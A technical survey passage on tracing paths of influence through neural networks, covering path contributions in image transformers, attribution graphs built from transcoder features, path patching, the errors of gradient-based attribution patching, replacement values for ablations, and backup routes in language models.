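### Heads and skip connections in an image transformer

Liu and colleagues applied path contributions to ViT-B/16, an image classifier that cuts a picture into patches and treats them as tokens. The model has 12 blocks of 12 attention heads each. Liu's team chose two blocks at a time. In each block, a path goes either through one of the 12 heads or around them through the skip connection. This makes 13 options per block and 13 × 13 = 169 groups of paths for each pair of blocks.

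A group's score is the total contribution of its paths, whichever routes they take through the other ten blocks. Backward passes with the other options set to zero give this total without a search. By completeness, the 169 totals add up to the change in the class score from the baseline, an average photograph, to the actual picture.

On 50 pictures of pill bottles, the largest part of the score depended on which blocks they chose:

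- For blocks 1 and 5, it came from paths that went around the heads of block 1 and through a head of block 5.
- For blocks 5 and 10, it came from paths that went through a head of block 5 and around those of block 10.
- For blocks 1 and 10, nearly all of it came from paths that went around the heads of both.

The heads of block 5 therefore matter a lot for this class, though scoring each block separately could have shown that too. Looking at pairs adds information about how heads combine. Paths through a head in both blocks had a small total, partly because some contributions cancelled out, but the contributions of particular pairs changed in size and even in sign from one pill bottle to the next. For blocks 1 and 5, the same pairs stood out in three other classes, so some of this computation may be common to many kinds of object. Liu and colleagues do not claim to know what the pairs do.

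The method avoids the exponential number of paths only by leaving most blocks unspecified. Specifying three blocks would give 2,197 groups, and specifying all twelve would give 13¹², or about 2 × 10¹³.

### One neuron per layer

Wang and colleagues kept single neurons as nodes in image transformers, but only those in the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. ViT-B/16 has 3,072 of these neurons in each of its 12 layers, so there are about 7 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose one per layer. Their greedy search scores 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 candidates and returns one list of 12 neurons.

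They required one neuron per layer because of an earlier result. When they ranked neurons individually in two transformers with almost the same structure but different pretraining, the most influential neurons were in nearly opposite layers. They argued that such a ranking cannot be used to trace information through the whole network, since it may skip entire layers.

Their joint attribution score takes the activations of the chosen neurons, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, and scales them all up together from zero to their actual values. If *F* is the probability that the model gives to the correct class, the score is

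$$\mathrm{JAS}=\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\right)\int_0^1\ \sum_{l=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_l}(\alpha w_1,\dots,\alpha w_n)\ d\alpha$$

The score resembles integrated gradients, but it multiplies every activation by every gradient instead of multiplying each activation by its own gradient. Suppose the output were 2*w*₁ + 5*w*₂, with activations *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 3. Raising both activations from zero to these values would add 2 + 15 = 17 to the output, but the score is (1 + 3) × (2 + 5) = 28. The score is therefore not a change in probability. Its average for the largest model was 1.0086, although a probability cannot rise by more than 1.

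The score also contains no derivative of one neuron with respect to another. It sets each chosen neuron's value directly, so a change in the first-layer neuron cannot reach the output through the second-layer one, and the score omits the signal that travels along the path. The method therefore finds a set of neurons, one from each layer, that together strongly affect the output but need not strongly affect one another.

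To test their choice of neurons, Wang and colleagues set those neurons to zero or doubled their values, then measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They compared choosing neurons by their score with picking the most active neuron in each layer and with a greedy search by path influence like the one used on BERT. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

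| Change to the neurons | Chosen by | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/32 | MAE-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | Activation | +0.07 | +0.16 | −2.80 |
| Set to zero | Path influence | −0.50 | −1.41 | −15.67 |
| Set to zero | Joint score | −2.40 | −5.28 | −26.50 |
| Doubled | Activation | −0.33 | −0.86 | −1.00 |
| Doubled | Path influence | +0.46 | +1.12 | +4.15 |
| Doubled | Joint score | +2.04 | +5.02 | +7.28 |

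Losing 26.5 points of accuracy after removing 12 neurons out of 36,864 is a large effect, so the joint score clearly finds important neurons. However, the comparison with path influence favors the joint score, because setting neurons to zero tests their combined effect, which the joint score is designed to estimate. Path influence estimates only the signal that passes through all of them in turn. The test therefore shows that the joint score finds sets of neurons that matter more, but not which method finds stronger paths.

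The gains from doubling are weaker evidence because the search uses the correct label, causing the same kind of label leakage as in the BERT study.

Wang and colleagues also found that pictures of the same class tend to share selected neurons, and that similar classes have similar sets of them. This suggests that these neurons respond to what the picture shows and are not just active in general.

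### Attribution graphs

In language models, single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so even a correctly ranked path through them can be hard to interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used learned features as nodes. They trained a transcoder, a separate network that approximates the model's feed-forward blocks using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. These units are the features, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as the word "digital". Their largest transcoder, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features. About a hundred features are active at each token.

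An attribution graph describes how the model produces its next token for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features at each token, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens and the most likely next tokens. It also has error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, so the outputs match the original model's exactly.

The method then makes the connections between features linear by freezing two things at the values they had on the prompt. One is the attention weights. The other is the set of factors that the model uses to keep its vectors at a steady size. Everything else between one feature and the next is addition and multiplication by constants. The edge from *s* to *t* is

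$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here *a*ₛ is the activation of *s*, and *w* is the derivative of *t*'s total input with respect to that activation. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. As long as the same features stay active, the derivatives don't change with the activations, so there is no need to average them along a line from a baseline. Each path's score is then a single product, and max-product search could rank the paths exactly.

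However, a signal can travel between two features through many combinations of attention heads and skip connections, and *w* is the sum of their signed contributions. Positive and negative contributions can therefore cancel within an edge, and one path through the features can represent many paths through the original model.

In one example, an 18-layer research model was given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph had three main sets of paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each set led through features for that word to features for outputting its first letter in the right position, and then to features for outputting "DAG".

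The word "National" had almost no influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which their method does not explain. This omission could be serious in tasks such as subject-verb agreement. In BERT, the strongest paths from the subject went mainly through the subject's key in the last layer, and freezing the attention weights would remove that route from the graph.

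### Adding up all paths with one matrix

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide which parts to keep, Ameisen and colleagues measure how much each node influences the output through all the paths to it. They first take the absolute value of each edge's weight, then divide it by the sum of the absolute weights of all edges into the same node. The weights into a node then add up to 1, and each is the share of the node's input that comes from one source node.

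They put these shares in a matrix *A*, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each sending node. Multiplying *A* by itself gives the two-step paths, because

$$(A^2)_{ts}=\sum_u A_{tu}\,A_{us}$$

adds up the products for every node *u* that could lie between *s* and *t*. In the same way, *A*³ covers the three-step paths, and so on. The graph has no loops, so no path is longer than some number of steps *m*, and every higher power of *A* is zero. If *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any matrix unchanged when multiplied by it, then

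$$(I-A)(I+A+A^2+\dots+A^m)=I-A^{m+1}=I$$

because all the terms in between cancel. The long bracket is therefore the inverse of *I* − *A*, and subtracting *I* from it leaves the sum over all paths:

$$A+A^2+\dots+A^m=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

Suppose the graph has three nodes. An input *a* feeds a feature *b* with an edge of 4 and the output *t* with an edge of 2, and *b* feeds *t* with an edge of −2. All of *b*'s input comes from *a*, so that share is 1. The output gets equal amounts from *a* and *b* once the minus sign is gone, so those shares are 0.5 each. With rows and columns in the order *a*, *b*, *t*,

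$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad (I-A)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\1&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Subtracting *I* from the second matrix leaves 1 and 0.5 in the bottom row, which are the influences of *a* and *b* on *t*. The influence of *a* is the sum of 0.5 from the direct path and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 from the path through *b*.

In the original graph, *a* raises the output by 2 directly and lowers it by 2 through *b*, so its net effect is zero. Using absolute values keeps *a* from looking irrelevant, but the influence score no longer measures its contribution to the output. The shares always trace back fully to the nodes that have no inputs, so *a* would get a score of 1 even if all its edges were a hundred times weaker.

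To prune the graph, the program first ranks the nodes by their influence on the likely next tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, and keeps the top nodes that together account for 80% of the total. It then ranks the remaining edges by their share multiplied by the influence of the node they lead to, and keeps the top edges that account for 98% of that total. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. Pruning usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

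On 20 prompts, they also removed features one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The influence score predicted the change better than the direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did. This supports using the score to choose nodes, but it does not test individual paths.

### What a graph costs

The software library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) builds attribution graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. The number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, so the matrix grows with the square of that length, as does the table of derivatives for GPT-2 small. The library therefore lets the user limit the number of nodes.

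Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, extended the library to Gemma-3-4B, which takes images and text as input. They limited each graph to 7,500 features. A 7,500 by 7,500 matrix takes about 225 MB at four bytes per entry, roughly 1/11,000 of the size of the 2.5 TB table. With thresholds of 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, computing the graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on one H100, a data-centre GPU.

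The work before and after this takes far longer. Training the transcoders took about 60 hours on eight H100s. To interpret the features in one graph, Yang and colleagues collected examples of what activates them, which took 20 GPU-hours for about 1,000 features. People then grouped the features by hand. One of their graphs began with a picture of Mars and contained features for "space shuttle", although no space shuttle appeared in the picture or the prompt.

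### Why ranking edges does not rank paths

The final attribution graph is a subgraph, meaning a selection of nodes and edges. Most automatic methods for finding circuits in language models also produce subgraphs, and Liu and colleagues object that these methods do not measure what individual paths contribute. Even a small subgraph can contain a very large number of paths.

The strongest edges may not form a path. In the small network whose four paths are worth 4, 2, 6 and −5, the three edges with the largest contributions are *c* to *t* with 10, *s* to *a* with 6, and *b* to *c* with 6, and these do not connect *s* to *t*. Keeping the five strongest edges gives the path worth 4. The path worth 6 includes the edge from *s* to *b*, which has the smallest contribution, 6 − 5 = 1, so that path appears only if the analyst keeps all eight edges.

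Adding up absolute values would solve this particular problem, since the edge from *s* to *b* would then have the highest total, 6 + 5 = 11. But strong edges can also join into a weak path when there is no cancellation. In the earlier example with two inputs, the four paths through *m* scored 2, 1.5, 0 and 3. Adding up the scores for each half of the route gives:

| Part of the path | Total of the paths that use it |
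|---|---|
| *s* to *m* through *a* | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 |
| *s* to *m* through *b* | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| *m* to *t* through *c* | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| *m* to *t* through *d* | 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 |

Joining the two halves with the highest totals gives the path through *a* and *d*, which scores 1.5. The best path, through *b* and *d*, scores 3. The halves of the first path are strong on different inputs, which the edge totals don't show.

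Some methods follow individual paths but then merge them. Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, studied a language model that reads lists of active genes and names the type of cell. They started from one feature, kept the features that contributed most to it, and repeated this for each feature they kept. For a cell from the lining of a blood vessel, they combined the resulting paths into a subgraph in which three genes known to be active in such cells contributed strongly. They describe the circuit as large and complex, with many features that are hard to interpret.

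### One best route per token

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, argue that adding up all paths can be misleading, and score each input token by its single best route instead. Their nodes are whole token vectors, and their edges come from attention weights, not derivatives. The strength of the edge from token *j* to token *i* in one layer is

$$c(i,j)=\tfrac12\left(\bar A_{ij}+\delta_{ij}\right)$$

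where *Ā* is the attention weight averaged over the layer's heads, and *δ* is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, to represent the skip connection. They treat the edge as an electrical resistor with a resistance of 1/*c*. The resistance of a route is the sum over its edges, and a token's score is 1 divided by the lowest resistance of any route from it to the position where the model gives its answer.

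Staying at the same token adds between 1 and 2 to the resistance. Moving to another token adds 10 if the attention weight is 0.2 and 100 if it is 0.02, so a single low attention weight can rule out a route. Dynamic programming finds the exact best route for every token in one backward sweep, which takes 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds on one processor thread.

The argument against adding up all routes starts with a count. In a left-to-right model, the number of routes from a token *d* positions before the answer, through *L* layers, is

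$$\binom{d+L-1}{L-1}$$

With 28 layers, there are 28 routes from the previous token and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. If all edges were equally strong, a score that multiplies the edge strengths along each route and adds up the results would be about 10²⁶ times as high for the distant token, regardless of its content. Jin and colleagues' score would be the same for both tokens. Real attention weights are not equal, but a related method called attention flow, which treats them as the capacities of pipes, ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts for the Qwen3 models.

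Jin and colleagues tested the scores by changing the input. They used four language models with up to 4 billion parameters and 576 prompts that they had not used to develop the method. Some prompts asked the model to look up a letter in a list of entries such as "river: M", and others asked questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. In each prompt they picked 12 tokens, replaced each with a random alternative of the same kind, and recorded how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. They did this twice with different alternatives and averaged the size of the change.

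| Comparison | Average rank correlation, by dataset |
|---|---|
| Best-route score with the measured effects | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| First replacement with second replacement | 0.59 to 0.71 |
| Best of the three standard scores with the measured effects | At most 0.37 |

The three standard scores were attention flow, the sum over all routes, and the token's distance from the answer. Jin and colleagues chose 27 comparisons with these scores in advance, and the best-route score did better in all of them. A much higher correlation with a single replacement would be hard to reach, given the measurement noise indicated by the agreement between replacements.

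Part of this success comes from the easier task of telling relevant tokens from irrelevant ones, because many of the 12 tokens held the answer or the key to it. In the lookup prompts, a score that only marked those tokens as relevant and all others as irrelevant would have reached 0.65 to 0.70, higher than the best-route score. Among the other tokens, whose effects were small and noisy, the best-route score reached only 0.19 to 0.33. On the Wikipedia questions, it did about 0.07 better than only marking the relevant words.

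In 94% to 100% of prompts, the best route from the token with the answer stayed at that token, moved once to the final position, and stayed there. For Qwen3 on the lookup tasks, the move usually happened in the same layer, such as layer 20 of 28. This suggests that the model reads the answer there, but Jin and colleagues have not tested this by changing that layer. Most prompts required copying only one piece of information, so the study provides little evidence about routes with several moves.

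Choosing a single route seems to matter more than the resistance formula. Ranking each token by the largest product of edge strengths along any route, as max-product search does, lowered the correlation by only 0.01 to 0.10.

The scores that failed give each edge a positive number, so routes can only add to each other. In a gradient graph, routes can also cancel, so the results are not evidence against every sum over paths. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that adds up signed effects over all paths through a linear approximation of the model. The method takes one forward and one backward pass and also covers queries and keys, which attribution graphs leave out.

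Jantsch and colleagues ranked the input tokens, then measured how much of the right answer's probability remained when they kept only the top tokens and when they removed them. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the difference between the two was 74.8 points for their method and 28.9 for the sum over attention routes. The average attention weight from the last token, which involves no multi-step paths, reached 72.4. They did not test the best-route score, but their result shows that a sum over all paths can identify important tokens when its edges carry signs and content. It also shows that questions whose answer the model can copy from the text are a poor test of any method for tracing long paths.

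## Whether a high-influence path matters to the model

A path's score uses gradients to estimate how much signal passes along the path. Testing whether the model depends on the path requires changing it and measuring the output. The score and the test can disagree because other paths can offset a strong path or take over when that path is cut.

### Strong paths that cancel

Neuron 13 in the first hidden layer of the three-layer digit classifier is the one mentioned earlier that is active on pictures of a 3 but barely changes the score for 3. Liu and colleagues picked it because it is often active and usually important, but its activity poorly predicts its effect. On pictures of other digits, it consistently lowers the score for 3.

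On pictures of a 3, the neuron's positive and negative paths nearly cancel. Their totals are still about as large as those for other scores on which it has a big net effect, such as 9, which it raises, and 8, which it lowers. Some neurons further along these paths also had almost no net effect because their positive and negative paths nearly cancelled, while others had almost none because their paths were all weak.

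Across the first hidden layer, as noted earlier, the ratio of total size to net effect was about three times as high for paths as for edges. The ratio can't be lower for paths, because splitting a number into parts never reduces the sum of their sizes. In the small network whose four paths are worth 4, 2, 6 and −5, the two edges leaving *s* carry 6 and 1. The sizes of the edges add up to 7, the same as the net effect, while the sizes of the paths add up to 17, about 2.4 times the net effect. The ratio stays the same only if all the paths through each edge have the same sign, so a threefold increase means that opposing paths often share an edge.

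This makes the strongest path alone a risky guide to what matters. In the small network, the strongest path runs through *b*, but *b* makes less difference than *a*. If the network were linear and *s* rose by 1, the output would rise by 7. Holding *b* at its old value would reduce the rise to 6, while holding *a* would reduce it to 1. *b* matters more on an input that silences *d*, because nothing then offsets the path through *c*, and holding *b* would lower the output by the full 6.

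### Intervening on one path

Replacing a neuron's value changes every path through it, so testing a single path requires a finer intervention. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give each path its own copy of the input. Their example is a network with two blocks, *f*₀ and *f*₁, and a skip connection around each. Written out with a separate copy of *x* for every path, its output is

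$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big)+f_0(x_1)+x_0$$

With the same input in all four copies, this is the original network. To cut the path through both blocks, the analyst puts a different input, called the counterfactual, into *x*₃ and leaves the other three alone. A hypothesis names the paths that matter. These receive the real input, all the others receive the counterfactual, and if the hypothesis is right, the output should hardly change. The score is

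$$\text{proportion explained}=1-\frac{\text{average change when the other paths get the counterfactual}}{\text{average change when all paths get the counterfactual}}$$

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this to test a well-known account of how a small transformer repeats text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model can predict "athan" because an attention head called an induction head attends to the token after the earlier "N" and copies it. In the simplest version of this account, the head's values and queries come straight from the tokens, and its keys come from one earlier head that records the previous token.

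On a scale where 0% is as bad as cutting all the paths through the two induction heads, the claim about values scored 64%, the claim about queries 49% and the claim about keys 53%. All three together scored only 28%. Adding the paths through first-layer heads that read the same token raised the score for values to 86% and for queries to 73%. A similar revision barely improved the score for keys, and the three revised claims together scored 49%. The simple account was right about some important paths but left out much of what the heads use.

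The result also depends on how one averages the changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take the size of the change on each input before averaging. Averaging first can make a poor hypothesis look good, because inputs on which the cut helps offset inputs on which it hurts. A poor hypothesis can also score close to 100% when the network is usually right and very confident, because replacing the whole input does so much damage that any other error is small by comparison.

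### One function, three answers

The toy model that computes *d* = *a* + *b* − *a* × *b* shows how path patching and path contributions differ. Neuron *c* computes the product, and the baseline, which also serves as the counterfactual, is 0 for both inputs. With a copy of the input for each path, the output is

$$a_1+b_1-a_2b_2$$

The effect of a path is the output with the path minus the output without it. We can measure this with all the other paths in place (removing one path) or with all the others cut (keeping one path). If we remove the path from *a* through *c*, *a*₂ becomes 0 and so does the product, so the effect is −*ab*. If we keep only this path, *b*₂ is 0, so the product is 0 with or without the path and the effect is 0.

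The path's contribution lies halfway between, at −*ab*/2, which matches the −1/2 calculated earlier for inputs of 1.

A fourth measure, the Shapley value, comes from economics. It adds inputs one at a time and averages their effects over all orders. Half of the orders add *b*₂ before *a*₂, which makes the path's effect −*ab*. The effect is 0 in the other half, so the average is again −*ab*/2.

| Path | Contribution | Effect when removed alone | Effect when kept alone | Shapley value |
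|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *d* | *a* | *a* | *a* | *a* |
| *a*, *c*, *d* | −*ab*/2 | −*ab* | 0 | −*ab*/2 |
| *b*, *c*, *d* | −*ab*/2 | −*ab* | 0 | −*ab*/2 |
| *b*, *d* | *b* | *b* | *b* | *b* |
| Sum | *a* + *b* − *ab* | *a* + *b* − 2*ab* | *a* + *b* | *a* + *b* − *ab* |

When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. The effects of removing single paths add up to 0 because they include the product twice, and the effects of keeping single paths add up to 2 because they leave it out. Only the contributions and the Shapley values add up to 1. Each patching result still correctly measures the effect of its own intervention, so an analyst who wants to know what happens when one path fails should use −*ab*.

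Liu and colleagues note that contributions and Shapley values agree whenever the output is linear in each copy of the input while the others stay fixed. In a fully linear network, removing a single path also gives the same number. Neurons that switch on and off break this condition. Suppose a neuron outputs *a* + *b* − 2 if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the inputs move in a straight line from 0 to *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. The neuron fires only over the last third of the line, so *a* contributes 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 and *b* contributes 1/3. Neither input can make the neuron fire alone, so whichever is added last raises the output from 0 to 1, and both Shapley values are 1/2. Removing either path has an effect of 1.

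### A hundred paths in a digit classifier

To see how much this matters in a trained network, Liu and colleagues took the 100 strongest paths through neuron 13 to the score for 3 and patched each one, using a black image as the counterfactual. A path's patching effect can depend on the rest of the network, so they ran the test in 3,001 settings. They left everything else intact in one setting, and in the others they set each of the other 127 neurons in the first hidden layer to its value on the black image with a probability of 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5.

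The contributions followed the patching effects closely, and the difference between the two was much smaller than many of the differences between settings. For every combination of ten digits and ten output scores, patching all the positive paths, all the negative paths or all 16,384 paths changed the output by almost exactly the sum of their contributions.

This is good evidence that path contributions can predict the effects of interventions, and it shows that the large cancelling totals are real effects. But it covers only one neuron in a small network. The settings also left the neuron's own remaining paths in place, so they did not test how the 100 paths depend on each other. Liu and colleagues state that agreement is not guaranteed in general.

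### Gradients against interventions in language models

Comparisons in language models usually concern whole components, such as attention heads. In activation patching, the researcher replaces a component's value with its value on a contrasting prompt and measures the change in the output. Attribution patching takes less computation and estimates that change by multiplying the change in the component's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that value. This gradient is the sum over all paths from the component to the output.

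Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimated effects with measured ones on 14 pairs of models and tasks. For the five components with the largest measured effects, the average error of the estimates was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. Some of their results are below. In the names task, the model has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

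| Model and task | One gradient | Gradient with curvature correction | Average of ten gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 15% | 6% | 3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22% | 47% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 52% | 43% | 41% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 69% | 66% | 64% |

The curvature correction comes from the next term of the Taylor series. If *M* is the output score, *δ* the change in the component's value and *H* the matrix of second derivatives, the estimate becomes

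$$\nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\,\delta$$

Averaging gradients between the two values, as integrated gradients does, reduced the error on the names task in GPT-2 from 18% to 3%, but helped much less on the factual tasks. The GPT-2 result supports averaging in path scores too. In principle, an average over enough points gives the exact effect of changing a single component, but using 35 points instead of 10 did not reduce the error on the names task in Pythia. Using too few points therefore can't fully explain the remaining errors.

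A good overall ranking can still contain serious mistakes. In GPT-2, the gradient estimates identified 19 of the 20 heads with the largest measured effects on the names task. But one head known to detect repeated tokens ranked 7th by patching and only 27th by gradient, because the gradient estimate of its effect was too small by a factor of 4.4.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the rest of the network, which responds differently once the component has changed. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Layer normalisation, the step that keeps a transformer's vectors at a steady size, was an earlier suspected cause. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this by removing the step from GPT-2, and the agreement between gradients and patching did not significantly improve.

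Reliability also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the two measures in π0.5, a model that controls robots. In the lookup tasks of Jin and colleagues, multiplying each input by its gradient gave scores that correlated at only 0.18 to 0.33 with the effect of replacing a token, far lower than their best-route score did.

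The gradient's errors follow a pattern, so they can be partly corrected. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, and that the gradient estimates for the same components tended to be wrong in the same direction on different prompts. By patching components on a few prompts and reusing the measured errors, they reduced the error in average effects on a factual task by 75% to 79%. An analyst who ranks paths could similarly patch a sample of them before trusting the rest. Path scores may need this check more than component scores, because errors on individual paths can offset each other in a component's total.

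### How few paths carry the output

In the three-layer digit classifier, less than 0.1% of the more than one billion paths account for half of the change in the output, a much smaller fraction than for edges or neurons. The fraction of paths needed to reproduce neuron 13's pattern of effects on the ten digit scores was about 100 times smaller than the fraction of later neurons needed.

Cancellation may explain part of this. Liu and colleagues measure coverage as the selected paths' total contribution divided by the change in the output. Suppose the positive paths add up to 10 and the negative ones to −9, so that the output rises by 1. Positive paths contributing 0.5, a twentieth of the positive total, then cover half of the change. Contributions cancel more among paths than among neurons, so a smaller fraction of paths can cover half of the change even if influence is not more concentrated.

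A small percentage of paths can also be so many that each one does very little. If a million paths together supplied half of the output, each would supply a two-millionth of it on average. With coarser nodes, a few paths can account for much of the output. In the retina model, whose nodes are cell types, 3 of 256 paths together reproduced a cell's receptive field at one moment (the pattern of light to which it responded) with a correlation of 0.95.

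### When the chosen part works for the wrong reason

To check that a few paths carry most of the output, the studies of the LSTM and BERT deleted the other paths and tested whether the network still gave the same answer. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) showed that a part of the network can pass this test without having played any role in the original answer.

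The problem comes from neurons that output 0 on the given input, called dead neurons. Suppose *p* has the value 2 and *q* the value 3. A third neuron, *r*, outputs *p* − *q* if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the network's output is *r* + (2/3)*q*. Originally *r* is dead, so the output of 2 comes entirely from *q*. If we delete *q* by setting it to zero, *r* rises to 2 and the output is still 2, but it now comes from a neuron that contributed nothing in the original network.

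Khakzar and colleagues wrote a pruning method that exploits this on purpose:

1. Estimate each neuron's importance as the size of its value times its gradient.
2. Remove the least important neuron that is not silent.
3. Recalculate the importance of the rest, since some silent neurons may now have become active.
4. Repeat until only the desired number of neurons remains.

The method meets the usual pruning objective of keeping a small set of neurons while preserving the network's response. In a test on the image classifier VGG-16 with 1,000 photographs, it kept 10% of the neurons, and about 69% of those had been silent in the original network. An existing method learns how far to turn each neuron up or down. When every neuron started at its normal strength, about 8% of the neurons this method selected had been silent in the original network. Its selections matched the originally active neurons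 much less closely when it started from random strengths.

They also generated images that strongly activated each reduced network. For a photograph of figs, the neurons chosen by their contribution to the original response produced an image of figs, while most of the selections made by pruning produced something like noise.

Ranking by contribution avoids this failure because a silent neuron has a value of zero, so it contributes nothing. In the example, every path through *r* scores zero at every point on the line from a zero baseline. The analyst should therefore choose the paths on the intact network, before deleting anything. Even then, deleting the rest can activate silent neurons on the chosen paths. Holding the other neurons at their original values would prevent this, and Khakzar and colleagues do so when they calculate gradients. But the analyst then can't tell whether the chosen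 paths are enough, because the output on that input stays the same whichever paths are kept.

### What to put in place of a removed part

A test's result also depends on the value that replaces a removed component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, because nothing in training makes it a neutral value. Other common choices are the component's average over many inputs, its value on a contrasting input, and a constant chosen to do the least damage.

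Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place these choices on a single scale. They use pairs of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false one. If a neuron has the value *a*(*x*) on one prompt and *a*(*x*′) on its partner, with the midpoint *m*, then replacing its value with *v* gives a dose of

$$\lambda=\frac{2\,(m-v)}{a(x')-a(x)}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it midway between its values on the two prompts, so it no longer distinguishes them, and a dose of −1 gives it its value on the partner prompt. Suppose the neuron's value is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2 × (4 − 0)/(3 − 5) = −4, far beyond the −1 of a swap. If its average over all inputs is 4.5, setting it to that average gives a dose of 0.5, which leaves half of the signal in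 place. For a neuron with the values 1 and −1, setting it to zero would remove the signal completely. Two researchers who both report that they "removed" a neuron may therefore have changed it in very different ways.

A contrasting input can hide part of the mechanism too. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes pairs of programming prompts that share the same variable name. Swapping the model's internal values between the two prompts leaves the name unchanged, so the test misses the components that copy it. Replacing the internal values with averages over many prompts would reveal those components.

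The choice of replacement doesn't always change the conclusion. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a language model learned from examples to give sums that were one too high. Removing certain attention heads made it return to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value specific to each input. But *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites work in which scores for whole circuits changed substantially with the replacement, so trying more than one is safer.

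### Routes that take over

Cutting an important path may have little effect if the model can reach the same answer another way. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for such alternatives in two language models (*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, 2026). They tested each model on 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". For each prompt, they searched for a chain of layers that is enough to process the name.

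The layers outside the chain received values from a similar prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the chain was sufficient. The search skipped as many layers as possible at each step. It was first limited to chains that ended by the layer after which the intact model needs no further processing of the name, then repeated without this limit.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
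| Average length of the first chain | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Layer where it ends, on average | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Prompts with a different second chain | 80% | 83% |
| Average length of the second chain | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Layer where it ends, on average | 13.9 | 18.1 |

In about a third of prompts, joining the start of one chain to the end of the other also gave the right answer. Since the search was greedy and used only two limits, there may be many more working chains.

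Hochman and colleagues found chains of whole layers by intervention, without gradients, and their results raise a problem for any test that keeps only one path. Several routes can pass such a test for the same fact, so passing shows that a route can produce the answer, not that the model normally uses it. They leave open whether the deeper layers do this work in an undisturbed run or whether the alternative routes are leftovers from training. The choice of intervention also affects which routes are found. When the skipped layers received an earlier representation of the same name instead of the representation of Bill Gates, the second chain in LLaMA ended at layer 17.7 on average.

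Tests that remove components can miss important ones if the model has backups for them. In GPT-2's names task, three attention heads copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the right name's lead of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' separate effects would suggest.

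Gradients on the intact model barely reveal these backups. Gong and colleagues measured how often a ranking places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, where guessing would give 50%. The best gradient ranking reached 67%. Their own method ranks heads by how much the effect of removing each one grows after the three main heads are removed, and it reached 94%. They also prove that, in the intact model, a completely dormant backup can have the same value and gradient as an irrelevant component, and removing either has no effect.

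Ahmad and colleagues argue that many apparent backups are already active before the main path is removed. In four language models that judged statements true or false, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the right answer's lead. Other neurons pushed against the right answer in proportion to the signal from these main neurons. Removing a main neuron therefore weakened the opposition too, and did less damage than expected. The apparent backup may be a negative path losing its input rather than another path switching on.

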